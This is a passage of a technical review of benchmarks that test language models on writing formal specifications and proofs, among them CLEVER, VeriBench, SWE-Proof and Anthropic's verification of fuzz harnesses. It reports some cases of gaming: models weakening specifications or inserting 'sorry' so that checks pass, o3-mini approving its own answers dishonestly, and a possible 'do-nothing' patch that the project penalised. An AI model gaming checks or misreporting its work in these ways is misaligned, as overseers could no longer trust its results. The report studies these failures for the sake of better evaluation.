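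A model can also lose marks because its writing habits differ from those of the person who wrote the reference. In the first run, Claude judged 22 of its specifications to be defensible but different from the reference. Fifteen of these were stronger than the reference and one was weaker. For GPT-5.4 the pattern was reversed, with four stronger and 12 weaker.

Sosso and colleagues tried to close the gap in two ways. They first gave the agents guidelines on edge cases and style, along with examples and test cases. Then they took the 105 problems on which the specification Claude wrote with guidance had not been proved equivalent, and asked it to write a specification for each admissible reading, up to four per problem. Claude wrote 290 specifications, but only 15, covering 11 problems, matched the reference.

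### Valid specifications and matching ones

The audit reports two numbers for each run. The first counts "valid" specifications, which the agent judged to be admissible readings of the description, even if the reference was faulty or took a different reading. The second counts specifications that Lean confirmed as equivalent to the reference, which is CLEVER's own rule. The last column below covers only the 80 problems with sound references and helper definitions.

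| Model | Prompt | Judged valid (of 161) | Proved equivalent (of 161) | Proved equivalent (of 80 sound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Simple | 147 | 59 | 58 |
| | Guided | 157 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | Simple | 136 | 49 | 48 |
| | Guided | 140 | 56 | 55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Simple | 121 | 34 | 33 |
| | Guided | 123 | 42 | 41 |

In Claude's first run, 88 specifications were valid but not equivalent to the reference. Claude attributed 66 of these mismatches to a faulty reference and the other 22 to a different reading of the problem. It found a mistake in its own specification in only ten problems, and ran out of time on four. Across its three runs, it produced a valid specification for 159 problems, or 98.8%.

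Verdicts of "valid" rest on weaker evidence than verdicts of "equivalent". A fresh copy of the model that wrote each specification judged whether it was valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's verdicts and found its arguments sound, but they didn't inspect those of the other two models in the same way. The CLEVER team confirmed the faults in the benchmark but not the quality of the new specifications. Claude later found more mistakes in its specifications while trying to prove programs correct, so 147 is probably a little too high.

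The figure for sound references avoids most of these doubts. In its first run, Claude saw only the description and had one attempt. Lean confirmed that its specification matched the reference in 58 of the 80 cases, and Claude judged another 12 valid. A model from early 2026 could therefore usually turn the description of a short, familiar programming problem into a correct formal specification.

With half of the references faulty, even a perfect model would have lost a large share of the marks. But the faults can't explain why the 2025 systems proved only one to three equivalences, since 80 references were sound. Those systems either wrote wrong specifications or couldn't find the proofs. The proofs are a likely obstacle, because they were long and most of the specifications compiled. Sosso and colleagues didn't check the older specifications, so nobody knows how many were right. The early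 score was good evidence that those systems couldn't complete CLEVER's proofs in ten minutes, but not that they misunderstood the requests.

Claude's mistakes in its own specifications also differed in kind from those in the references. It rarely misused Lean's notation. Most often it left out a condition or got a relation wrong. The guidelines reduced the number of faulty specifications from ten to two.

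### Programs and their proofs

The second half of the task had 78 sound references, after two more problems were excluded as unsolvable as stated. GPT-5.4 wrote and verified programs for 72 of them (92.3%), Claude for 70 and Kimi for 53. Under CLEVER's full rule, which also requires a proof of equivalence, GPT-5.4 solved 56 of all 161 problems, Claude 55 and Kimi 35. Claude's extra specifications raised its total to 59.

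The rise from 1 to 59 isn't due to newer models alone, because the new agents also had more time and better tools for searching and checking. Claude's typical proof attempt took almost seven minutes, and writing a specification or a program took nearly a minute and a half. At that pace, all four stages would have taken about 16 minutes, over the ten minutes allowed in 2025.

Claude verified programs for 104 of the 161 references, but 34 of those 104 references misstate the task. The agents could see the reference while they wrote the program, and they often adapted the program to it. This was easiest when a fault made the reference weaker. Claude verified programs for 13 of the 17 references with such faults, but for only 21 of the 64 other faulty references. Verifying programs against a specification is therefore a poor way to find its faults. Comparing the specification with an independently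 written one exposed about twice as many.

Sosso and colleagues also had each agent write a program and verify it against the agent's own specification. They excluded only the four unsolvable problems. When success in either of two runs counts, Claude produced a valid specification and a verified program for 151 of the remaining 157 problems (96.2%), GPT-5.4 for 90.4% and Kimi for 75.2%.

This is the audit's highest end-to-end result and the one that needs the most caution. Unlike in VERINA, the models proved their programs correct against specifications they wrote themselves, and the only safeguard is the verdict that those specifications are valid. For 60 of Claude's 151 successes, a machine-checked proof also showed that the specification was equivalent to the reference. The other 91 depend on Claude's judgement of its own specification, although in many of these the reference was faulty,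 so equivalence could not be proved.

### What the models may have seen

CLEVER's problems and references went online in February 2025, before any of the three models was released, so the models may have trained on them. Sosso and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine the audit. A model that remembered the references would tend to reproduce them, mistakes included, and would then easily prove the equivalence. But the agents rejected half of the references, with counterexamples that anyone can check. The models also had few proofs to copy, since the benchmark contains only four complete correctness proofs and no equivalence proofs for its 161 problems.

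They also tested GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, according to OpenAI. On a random sample of 16 problems, it flagged the reference as faulty in seven of the nine problems with a faulty reference and in none of the others. It completed 31 of 80 proof tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 52. GPT-5.4 may have done better because it had seen CLEVER or because it is the stronger model, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

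HumanEval's descriptions and Python solutions have been public since 2021, long before GPT-5.1's cut-off, so every model in the audit was probably trained on these problems. A counterexample to a faulty reference is still valid, but the high rates of valid specifications are weaker evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar request, where it couldn't fill gaps in the description from memory.

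### Repairing the test

Many of the faults follow patterns that software could look for while people write a specification. Sosso and colleagues recommend combining random testing with an agent that reviews the result. Testing alone would probably miss many faults. According to the audit, an earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications this way flagged 18 problems, while the agents found 80 faulty references.

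For descriptions that can be read in more than one way, they suggest more precise wording, or having a language model repeatedly find and resolve ambiguities before scoring until none remain. For problem 30, a few words about the order of the numbers would be enough. But each clarification also removes part of what is being tested, because writing a specification includes noticing when a request is ambiguous.

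Where equivalence is too hard to prove, the team proposes combining several checks, including model judges, tests of the specification and an attempt to write a program that meets it. Trying to write such a program had revealed contradictory and overly weak specifications that the equivalence proof missed. The team also recommends harder tasks, with several functions or a whole code repository, because CLEVER's short exercises no longer separate Claude from GPT-5.4, which were only two problems apart on the 78 sound references.

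## VerifyThisBench and VeriBench: writing everything at once

VerifyThisBench and VeriBench require a model to write the program, the specification and the proof together, so the model also chooses what to prove. It can avoid a hard proof by making a weaker claim about the same program, which is usually easier to verify. For example, a model that can't find the invariants for version (e) of the array example can drop postconditions until the verifier accepts the rest, leaving a specification like the one in version (d).

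### Competition problems in seven tools

VerifyThis is an annual competition in which people get about 90 minutes to specify, program and verify a solution to a problem described in plain language. The problems include sorting methods, sparse matrix multiplication and binary decision diagrams. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) collects 41 of these challenges from 2011 to 2024, with a total of 154 tasks. Some tasks involve writing a program based on pseudocode, and others involve proving a property.

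Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 had to attempt every task in each of seven tools. Dafny, Why3, Frama-C, VerCors and VeriFast are common in the competition. The other two are Verus and CBMC, which explores the possible runs of a C program, usually up to a fixed number of loop iterations. Each model had five attempts per task and received error messages after each failure.

Most answers didn't compile. Even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in this respect, only about a quarter of first attempts compiled. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest pass rate, 3.6% at the first attempt and 9.4% after feedback. After feedback, it passed 101 of 1,078 combinations of task and tool, and 72 of those passes were in CBMC and Verus.

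An answer passes if the tool reports no errors, even if its specification is weak. Deng and colleagues therefore asked each model to judge whether its own verified answers matched the problem. They call the result "coherence". On average, the models approved only 43% of the answers that had passed.

The models' verdicts on their own answers varied widely. After feedback, GPT-4o had 20 accepted answers in Verus and judged that none of them matched the problem. Llama 3.3 had 27 and approved one, while o3-mini had 33 and approved 31. The researchers read some of the accepted answers and found most models' verdicts honest, but not o3-mini's. Excluding o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 39 answers (3.6%) that verified and that the model also approved. A model's approval of its own specification is weak evidence that the specification is right. A rejection is more credible, and it suggests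 that these models could often recognize a poor specification even when they couldn't produce a better one that verified.

### Filling in one part

Deng and colleagues also made an easier variant, VerifyThisBenchXS, by removing parts of human solutions. Of its 481 tasks, 195 lack the program and its proof hints, 196 lack the specification, and 90 lack only proof hints. None use Verus or CBMC, because the team had no human solutions in those tools. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, with 16.0% after feedback. In Dafny, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved one of the 74 tasks at the first attempt and 31 after feedback.

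After feedback, the models passed on average 9.5% of the tasks with missing specifications, 9.3% of those with missing programs and 6.3% of those with missing proof hints. Deng and colleagues conclude that models are most effective at reasoning about what a program should do. But a model that fills in a specification can choose a weak one that the given program easily satisfies, while a model that fills in invariants has to prove a fixed claim. The tasks also use different mixes of tools, with Why3 accounting for 60% of the missing specifications and only 29% of the missing proof hints.

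### From Python to Lean

In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026) give an agent a Python file containing a function, a short description and tests. The agent has to write a Lean file containing a translation of the function, tests, and theorems about the translation with their proofs. The researchers compare the agent's theorems with those in a reference file, which OpenAI's o3 drafted and people revised.

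The benchmark has 884 tasks. A core of 602 covers introductory exercises, HumanEval, classical algorithms, functions from Python's standard library and security problems. The other 282 come from fields such as aerospace, medical devices and cryptography. The main scores cover only 176 reference files from the core.

Miranda and colleagues point out that a proof in the Lean file doesn't certify the Python program, because nobody has proved that the Lean and Python versions behave alike. In their sample reference, a simplified binary search, the two versions differ when the target is smaller than every element. The Python function moves its right-hand boundary to −1 and stops. The Lean version uses natural numbers, in which 0 − 1 is 0, so the boundary stays at 0 and the search never ends.

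The launch post, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench*, has an example of a file that looks finished but isn't. In shortened form, it amounts to this:

```lean
def myAdd (a b : Nat) : Nat := Nat.add a b

example : myAdd 1 2 = 3 := by native_decide

theorem correct (a b : Nat) : myAdd a b = a + b := by
  sorry
```

The file compiles and its test passes, but `sorry` stands in for the proof that the function adds any two numbers. The full example also states, without proving, that the order of the numbers doesn't matter. The missing correctness proof would take only one short line, but on harder tasks a file can look the same while all the difficult work remains undone.

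### Five factors in one score

VeriBench's combined score has five factors, each between 0 and 1.

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| IC1 | Whether the agent's file is well-formed |
| IC2 | The share of the agent's theorems with no `sorry` or `admit` in their proofs (0 if the file is ill-formed or states no theorems) |
| TE1 | An LLM judge's estimate of how closely the agent's theorems match the reference theorems |
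| D1 | Whether the reference program passes its tests |
| D2 | The share of reference theorems with no `sorry` or `admit` in their proofs |

The score is their geometric mean:

score = (IC1 × IC2 × TE1 × D1 × D2)^(1/5).

D1 and D2 describe the benchmark and not the agent, so Miranda and colleagues rank agents by a second score:

agent skill = (IC1 × IC2 × TE1)^(1/3).

With an ordinary average, a well-formed file could earn a third of the marks without proving anything. Multiplication prevents this, because a zero in any factor makes the whole score zero. The `myAdd` file therefore scores zero, since its IC2 is zero. (The launch post displays 0.26 for a file of this kind, which the published formula can't produce.)

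Two details make the scores more generous than they look. IC2 searches for `sorry` only within each theorem's own text, so a theorem counts as proved even if it relies on a lemma whose proof is missing. The team also averages each factor over all tasks before multiplying. Multiplying the factors for each task and then averaging could only give the same score or a lower one.

### Well-formed files, different theorems

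The agents in the main test used models from late 2025 and early 2026. Each had an hour per task, and Codex and Claude Code could run Lean as they worked. The single call to Sonnet 4.6 came with one worked example but no feedback. Leanstral is a model specialised in Lean.

| System | Agent skill | TE1 | IC1 | IC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 0.289 | 0.102 | 1.000 | 0.237 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 0.224 | 0.098 | 1.000 | 0.114 |
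| Single call (Sonnet 4.6) | 0.209 | 0.105 | 0.310 | 0.282 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.111 | 0.156 | 0.206 | 0.043 |
| Leanstral v2 | 0.103 | 0.058 | 0.292 | 0.065 |

Every file that Codex and Claude Code produced was well-formed, yet the estimated equivalence of their theorems to the reference theorems was only about 0.10. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest equivalence score of any system, 0.156, but it ran on a somewhat different set of tasks, and only 21% of its files were well-formed.

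The perfect scores for IC1 are less impressive than they seem, because an agent can always replace a failing proof with `sorry` to make the file compile. A single call can't revise its file after seeing an error. The single call's IC2 of 0.282 counts every ill-formed file as zero, so it proved an average of 91% of the theorems in the 31% of files that were well-formed. Claude Code, with the same model, proved 11%.

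Access to Lean made little difference to the choice of theorems. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.105 on equivalence in a single call and 0.098 in Claude Code. This makes sense, since Lean's error messages can show that a proof is broken but not that an important theorem is missing.

### What 0.156 measures

TE1 is an average rating. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the two sets of theorems three times and rated their equivalence from 0 to 10 each time. The team divided the median rating by ten. An average of 0.156 therefore doesn't mean that 15.6% of the theorems matched. It could come from weak resemblance on every task or close matches on a few.

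The evidence that such ratings agree with human judgement comes from a different judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, whereas Xie and Wang tested the judge they used in VCoT-Bench. GPT-5.3-Codex rated 75 candidate files for 25 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with those of five human raters, but the rank correlation, which measures whether the judge and the raters put the files in the same order, was only 0.38. The human raters also disagreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.50 between pairs, so their ratings are not a precise standard.

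Even a high correlation with human ratings wouldn't show that the scores are accurate, because the correlation would stay the same if the judge halved every rating. The figure of 0.156 could therefore be far too low even if the judge ranked the files well. To check this, Miranda and colleagues would need to compare Sonnet's average rating with the human average on the same files. The comparison between agents may also be biased, because Sonnet 4.6 judged answers that it had written.

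The human raters also used a different criterion from Sonnet's. They were told to rate how well the agent's theorems *cover* the reference theorems, with credit for a theorem that implies the reference. Sonnet rated *equivalence*, which can penalize a theorem for being stronger than the reference. Such a theorem may be better than the reference, as may the defensible specifications that failed CLEVER's equivalence test.

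The simplified reference for a function that returns the larger of two numbers shows how this can happen. Its two theorems state that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, and that the larger of a number and itself is that number. Both would also be true of a function that returns the smaller number. An agent could instead prove that the result is one of the two numbers and at least as large as both, which is true only of the correct answer. The two sets of theorems aren't equivalent, so a strict judge should give the agent's better specification a low rating.

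The references also have no complete proof for about 43% of their theorems (D2 is about 0.57), and some of those theorems may be false. The launch post says that people checked every theorem for a proof without `sorry`, but its next sentence gives the 0.57 figure. According to an audit in the paper, 82 of the 576 remaining `sorry` placeholders involve floating-point arithmetic or recursive definitions that Lean can't unfold in a proof. The other 494 are ordinary unfinished proofs.

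### Changes between versions

Miranda and colleagues have become more cautious about the measure. In a version from May 2026, they called it "theorem coverage" and reported a correlation between the judge and human raters of 0.52 before calibration and 0.70 after. They calibrated the judge by adjusting its scores to fit human ratings on some tasks, then tested the adjusted scores on others. In the July version, they renamed the measure "theorem equivalence" but left the scores unchanged. They no longer rely on the 0.70, because the available files don't contain what is needed to reproduce it. An attempt to reproduce it with GPT-5.3-Codex gave 0.61 before calibration and 0.21 after.

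The number of tasks in *VeriBench* also varies by source. One conference abstract gives 896, including a core of 614, and another gives 452. The May and July versions both give 884.

The July version describes TE1 as an estimate of equivalence in meaning. It doesn't claim that Lean has proved the theorems equivalent or not equivalent, that the judge's scores are calibrated to human ones, or that the reference theorems describe each program completely. But it claims that stating the right theorems is a bottleneck "at least as severe as proof search". The low scores are reasonable evidence that the agents' theorems usually differ from the references, but weaker evidence that the agents chose poor theorems. They also can't show which bottleneck is worse, because a judge's rating and a share of completed proofs aren't measured on the same scale.

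Proofs were a problem too. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues supplied the specifications for 153 VeriBench tasks, so the models only had to write programs and prove them correct. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs that passed the tests for 60 tasks, and GPT-5.1 did so for 44. Each model proved only one of its programs correct, even with up to 50 attempts at each proof. They found no counterexamples either, so the correctness of the other programs remained undecided.

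That result depends heavily on the set-up, which limited each response to 4,096 tokens. Amrollahi and colleagues found that the same procedure with Opus 4.6 verified 15% of the VERINA tasks, whereas EasyProver, with a newer model, later settled all of them.

### Choosing what to prove

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests the same model with its own specification and with a good one that somebody else wrote, to separate the choice of claims from the ability to prove them. It uses VeriCodeBench, a set of 400 problems divided equally between C, Java, Rust and Python. The Rust problems use Verus.

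People wrote a list of formal requirements for each problem. A program then uses fixed rules and an SMT solver to test whether the model's postconditions imply each required postcondition, so a stronger postcondition also gets credit. For preconditions, it tests whether the required ones imply the model's, as in VERINA's definition of soundness. In the array example, the specification in version (d) would cover the requirement that the result occur in the array but not that it be the largest element, so the answer would verify but fail the benchmark.

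This check needs no LLM judge, but it gives no credit for clauses it can't interpret, even if they are right. It can also be too lenient, because the published rule lets it consider only some of a model's preconditions. A model could write the required precondition, add another that excludes valid inputs, and still get credit for the first. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that coverage alone can't rule out overly restrictive specifications.

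Four models from 2025 and 2026 each had one attempt per program, with no repair. On average, 71% of their answers verified, but only about 44% both verified and covered every requirement. Claude Sonnet 5 did best. It verified 338 of the 400 programs against its own specifications, and about 60% of its answers met both conditions. When given the reference specifications instead, it verified 376 programs (94%).

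For many of these problems, then, Sonnet 5 could write a program and prove that it met all the requirements when it was given them, but it left something out when it wrote the specification itself. This is good evidence that choosing what to prove is a separate skill. The difference between 60% and 94% doesn't measure that skill exactly, because a reference specification also gives the model more information about the problem, including details that the description may leave unclear.

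Qian and colleagues tried to improve the specifications by having models list each requirement before formalizing it and then check the result for omissions. Average coverage rose for every combination of model and language, but the fuller specifications were often harder to satisfy. On the Rust problems, Kimi K2.7 Code's coverage of the requirements rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of programs that verified fell from 91 to 60, and the number that both verified and covered every requirement fell from 57 to 43. A benchmark that counted only accepted proofs would have shown a much larger decline than one that also required full coverage, and would have given the model a higher score for leaving requirements out.

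## SWE-Proof and 123 open-source libraries: real software

Requirements are even easier to leave out in existing software, where one request can affect several functions in different files. Most of this software has no formal specification, though the systems code in VeruSAGE-Bench does because experts wrote it to be verified. Two projects from autumn 2026 derive specifications from material that ordinary software projects already have. SWE-Proof uses accepted bug fixes, while Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, use fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash.

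### From a bug report to a theorem

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) builds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source Python projects. There, a model reads the issue and the code and submits a patch, and hidden tests check whether it resolves the issue. For each issue, SWE-Proof adds a formal specification and a program that provably meets it.

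One issue concerns a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that cuts off parts of certain histograms. This happens because Matplotlib computes the edges of the plot from a simplified outline instead of all its points. The specification requires every point to lie inside the returned box and each side of the box to touch at least one point. These are the two conditions from version (e) of the array example, applied to each side.

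The proof covers only the changed code. An agent rewrites that code in the verifier's language and summarizes each unchanged function that the code calls with an axiom, a statement that the proof may assume. In the Matplotlib example, the axiom is that a routine returns all the points when simplification is off. The team built each task for three verifiers: Nagini, which checks Python with an SMT solver; Velvet, which is built on Lean and also uses a solver; and Lean alone, where an agent writes the proofs. The tasks are small, with a median fix that adds four lines and removes two, and 350 of the 500 issues need no axioms.

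A language model writes the specifications with access to the issue, the accepted fix, the old code and the hidden tests. The old code and most mutants of the new code must then fail to verify. Other language models try to find a wrong program that the specification accepts or correct behaviour that it rejects. To check the rewriting, Ma and colleagues compare the verified program with the real function on at least 100,000 inputs. For Velvet and Lean, an agent first translates the program back into Python, and they call this translation the weakest link in the guarantee. They inspected some tasks by hand and found them correct, but don't say how many.

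Most of these checks test whether the specification agrees with the accepted fix, so a mistake or arbitrary choice in the fix may well appear in the specification too. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved their central claim, that a verified answer resolves the issue.

### What tests and proofs missed

The team tested one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released by mid-2026. The table gives averages over the three verifiers. A patch passes in the last column only if it passed the hidden tests, the agent's program verified, and at least two of three LLM judges agreed that the program and the patch do the same thing.

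| What the agent had | Passed the tests | Passed the tests and verified |
|---|---|---|
| Issue only | 85.0% | – |
| Issue and its own specification | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| Issue and the functions to change | 88.2% | – |
| Issue, the functions to change and its own specification | – | 91.1% |
| Issue and SWE-Proof's specification | 95.1% | 94.2% |

The two columns come from separate runs, so differences of about a point mean little.

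To find out what the hidden tests miss, Ma and colleagues had a language model write new tests for every patch that had passed with the issue alone. A patch no longer counted as passing if it failed a new test that the accepted fix passed. The success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, a loss of 134 of the 425 passing patches, or almost a third. The paper gives this loss as 26.8% of the passing patches, but that figure is the share of all 500 issues. Some of the 134 patches may still be acceptable, because an issue can allow behaviour that differs from the accepted fix, as some of CLEVER's descriptions did.

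When the agent wrote its own specification, the proof requirement ruled out almost no patches, because the agent only had to prove what it had chosen to specify. Three LLM auditors then examined these specifications without seeing the patches. They judged 92% of the specifications to be faulty where the patch had failed the hidden tests, and 51% where it had passed.

The most common fault was that the specification covered only part of the change. In a separate test, the agent had to write only a specification and a program that met it, and 56% of its specifications passed the audit. About 43% left out some of the behaviour the issue required, but only 4% accepted a buggy version of a function they did cover. SWE-Proof calls these omissions a lack of "faithfulness", a narrower use of the word than in this report. Opus 4.8 could usually specify a function precisely once it had decided to include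 it. This may also explain why agents that knew which functions to change did slightly better with their own specifications than without, although a three-point difference between single runs is weak evidence.

Ma and colleagues conclude that writing the specification is the bottleneck, and that formal specifications cover what tests miss. The results support the first conclusion well. The agent's rate of verified success rose by almost ten percentage points when it used SWE-Proof's specification instead of its own.

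The second conclusion is doubtful because it compares results from two different tests. Agents given a specification in structured English instead of a formal one passed the hidden tests on 97.8% of the issues, but the search for differences from the accepted fix cut this to 80.0%. The runs with formal specifications lost only about one percentage point at their final check, but that check was a proof against the specification. Ma and colleagues don't report putting the patches from those runs through the same search. The English specifications also led to slightly more passes on the hidden tests than the formal ones, so most of the gain there probably came from the information in the specification, such as the statement in the Matplotlib example that every point counts, which gives the agent most of the diagnosis.

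### Fuzz tests as specifications

In the project that Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents, nobody had to write a new specification for each library. The 123 libraries all take part in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each already had at least one harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's data to the library. For a C version of the array example, a harness could look like this:

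```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  if (size > 0) largest(data, size);
  return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer runs such a program on as many inputs as time allows. Anthropic and Theorem instead had Claude prove that it ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the process:

1. A compiler turns the library and harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It also inserts checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour.
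2. Software combines the compiled program with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem. The theorem covers every response from the operating system and every memory layout that the models allow.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new theorem about the patched version, and Claude has to prove that one.

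Claude could cheat in the last step by patching a library to do nothing, since it then couldn't crash. The project therefore penalizes patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs all patches for auditing.

Claude produced proofs for 239 harnesses. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts their total length at about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody needs to read the proofs, but users still have to trust the harness, the theorem, the models of the processor and operating system, and Rocq.

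Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. If a library had any of these bugs, the final theorem applies only to the repaired version.

The project is a demonstration by Claude's developer and has no scoring protocol, so the 123 libraries are not a pass rate. Its guarantees cover only single-threaded, statically linked programs running on hardware that works correctly. Raising the 64 MB limit requires a new theorem and a new proof, and the proofs take a lot of computing. Most servers and desktop computers don't use RISC-V. A week after Anthropic's report, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors,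 which are much more common.

Proving properties of compiled code removes one gap, which had allowed a verified Lean program to run on a runtime with a memory error. A compiled program that contains all its libraries also contains its runtime, so a proof about the whole program has to account for such an error.

### One route through a library

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, object that a harness is not meant to be a specification. A harness usually makes one fixed series of calls to the library, but other programs may use it differently.

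They illustrate this with a small library for reading a stream of bytes. Its harness opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. The read function limits each request to the stream's total length instead of the number of bytes that remain. This is harmless on the first read, but if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness never reads twice, so a proof that the harness can't crash is valid even though the library is unsafe in ordinary use.

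The team examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. On average, the harness used only 22% of the functions a library offers to other programs. The figure was 58% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads JSON data. A high figure wouldn't rule out the problem, since the harness for the stream library uses all three of its functions.

Lim and colleagues propose a "verification harness" that treats the input as a list of instructions and can make any series of legal calls. A language model extracts the rules for legal calls from the code and documentation, then writes the harness. The harnesses use 89% of the functions on average, and the researchers reviewed each one by hand.

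The paper's example harness leaves out some legal uses of the library, although Lim and colleagues intend a proof about the harness to cover every program that follows the library's rules. The harness computes the length of each read modulo 64, so it never requests the full 64 bytes, which the rules allow and the original harness does request. It also takes the length of a stream from a single byte, so no stream is longer than 255 bytes. Even a complete proof about this harness would not cover either case.

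### Why "never crashes" is easier to state

An XML parser and an image library do different things, but neither should crash. Software can therefore generate the same kind of theorem for both without information about their purpose, and few users would dispute that they want the theorem to hold. A full specification has to define the right result, which differs from function to function. This difference also affects testing because, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), logic bugs break a program's implicit rules and rarely cause failures that automated tools detect.

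The drawback is that the theorem does not constrain most of a program's behaviour. The harness for `largest` would expose a loop that reads one element too many, but it would accept a function that returns the smallest element or always returns 0. This makes it an even weaker specification than version (d). Some harnesses check more, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and asserting that the result equals the original. The proof then covers that property too, but a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged would also pass.

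A theorem that is easy to state can be very hard to prove. To rule out invalid memory accesses, Claude had to prove facts about the addresses and lengths the machine code uses that hold through every loop. The project is therefore strong evidence that a model can find proofs about large, ordinary programs.

The success with 123 libraries is much weaker evidence of a model's ability to write specifications, where scores on CLEVER, VeriCodeBench and SWE-Proof have been lower. It is more fairly compared with results on tasks that supply the theorem, where newer models had already settled all of VERINA's statements and proved all of VeriContest's. The success is compatible with the 56% of specifications that passed SWE-Proof's audit, because the two results measure different skills.

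Two smaller parts of the project went beyond crashes, according to OpenNET. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. The interpreter and CPython gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases. In both parts, a definition of correct behaviour already existed, but not in a form that a verifier could use. RFC 1950 is written in English, so the proof depends on how accurately the formal version captures it.

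### Is specification now the bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and modelling the system correctly. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe this, but the argument doesn't depend on the company's interest.

They also argue that a language model's formal version of a program may not match the program. VeriBench's Lean translations carry the same risk. In the SysMoBench benchmark, Claude had to formally describe Etcd, a database that keeps its copies consistent with a method called Raft. It returned more or less the published specification of Raft, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, formal descriptions of systems scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46%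 on agreement with the real system.

The theorem can also differ from what people meant. In an example from another benchmark, FaithformBench, a language model had to formalize an incorrect calculation step, which claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared `x` to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement was vacuously true and no longer contained the error. Some choices also have to be made by people before anyone can write a specification, such as whether a queue shared by several processes must preserve the order of its items and what should happen when memory runs out.

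Practitioners have reported similar results. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Lean to check a mathematical paper about cryptographic protocols. The trusted definitions were harder to write than the proofs.

The strongest reply is that many specifications don't have to be written one at a time. Theorem's *lf-lean* presents a tool that takes any Rocq source code and generates the theorem a correct Lean translation must satisfy. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* reports a proof that every program the compiler produces gives the same outputs as its source. In each case, one general rule specifies an unlimited number of programs. Theorem adds that as software grows, much of the work on it preserves existing behaviour, so the old code can serve as the specification for the new.

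Developers can reduce the risk of a wrong model too. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), an agent copied functions from CPython into Lean line by line, and each copy had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. A second agent has accepted 4,071 functions, and the work has led to 418 bug reports. Tolmach and Klaus also recommend such comparisons, along with mechanical translation, so they and their critics largely agree on how to reduce the risk.

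The reply works best when an existing program already has the right behaviour. Ma and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Pro, a set of larger changes to Python projects. The method failed with every verifier on 22 of the 266 tasks, mostly because the change only renamed or moved code. For such tasks, "behaves as before" would be a good specification. The other 244 tasks change what the program does, so the old code can't show what the new behaviour should be. The old code may also contain bugs, which a faithful translation would preserve.

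A second proof can help check some new specifications. *libshrincs* (2026), a cryptographic library in C, has a proof that the code meets its specification and a formalized argument that the specified scheme is secure. The second proof can expose a specification that is precise but insecure. This method requires a goal that is easier to state than the specification. Cryptography often has such a goal, but the calculation of a histogram's edges does not.

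Proofs are also still difficult, because fuller specifications usually need harder proofs. A proof about the harness for the stream library has to cover any number of reads, so it needs the invariant that the current position never passes the end of the stream. For real libraries, such invariants also have to describe data that persists between calls. Lim and colleagues agree that the main problem is now deciding what to prove, but they released their 29 harnesses without proofs, as open challenges.
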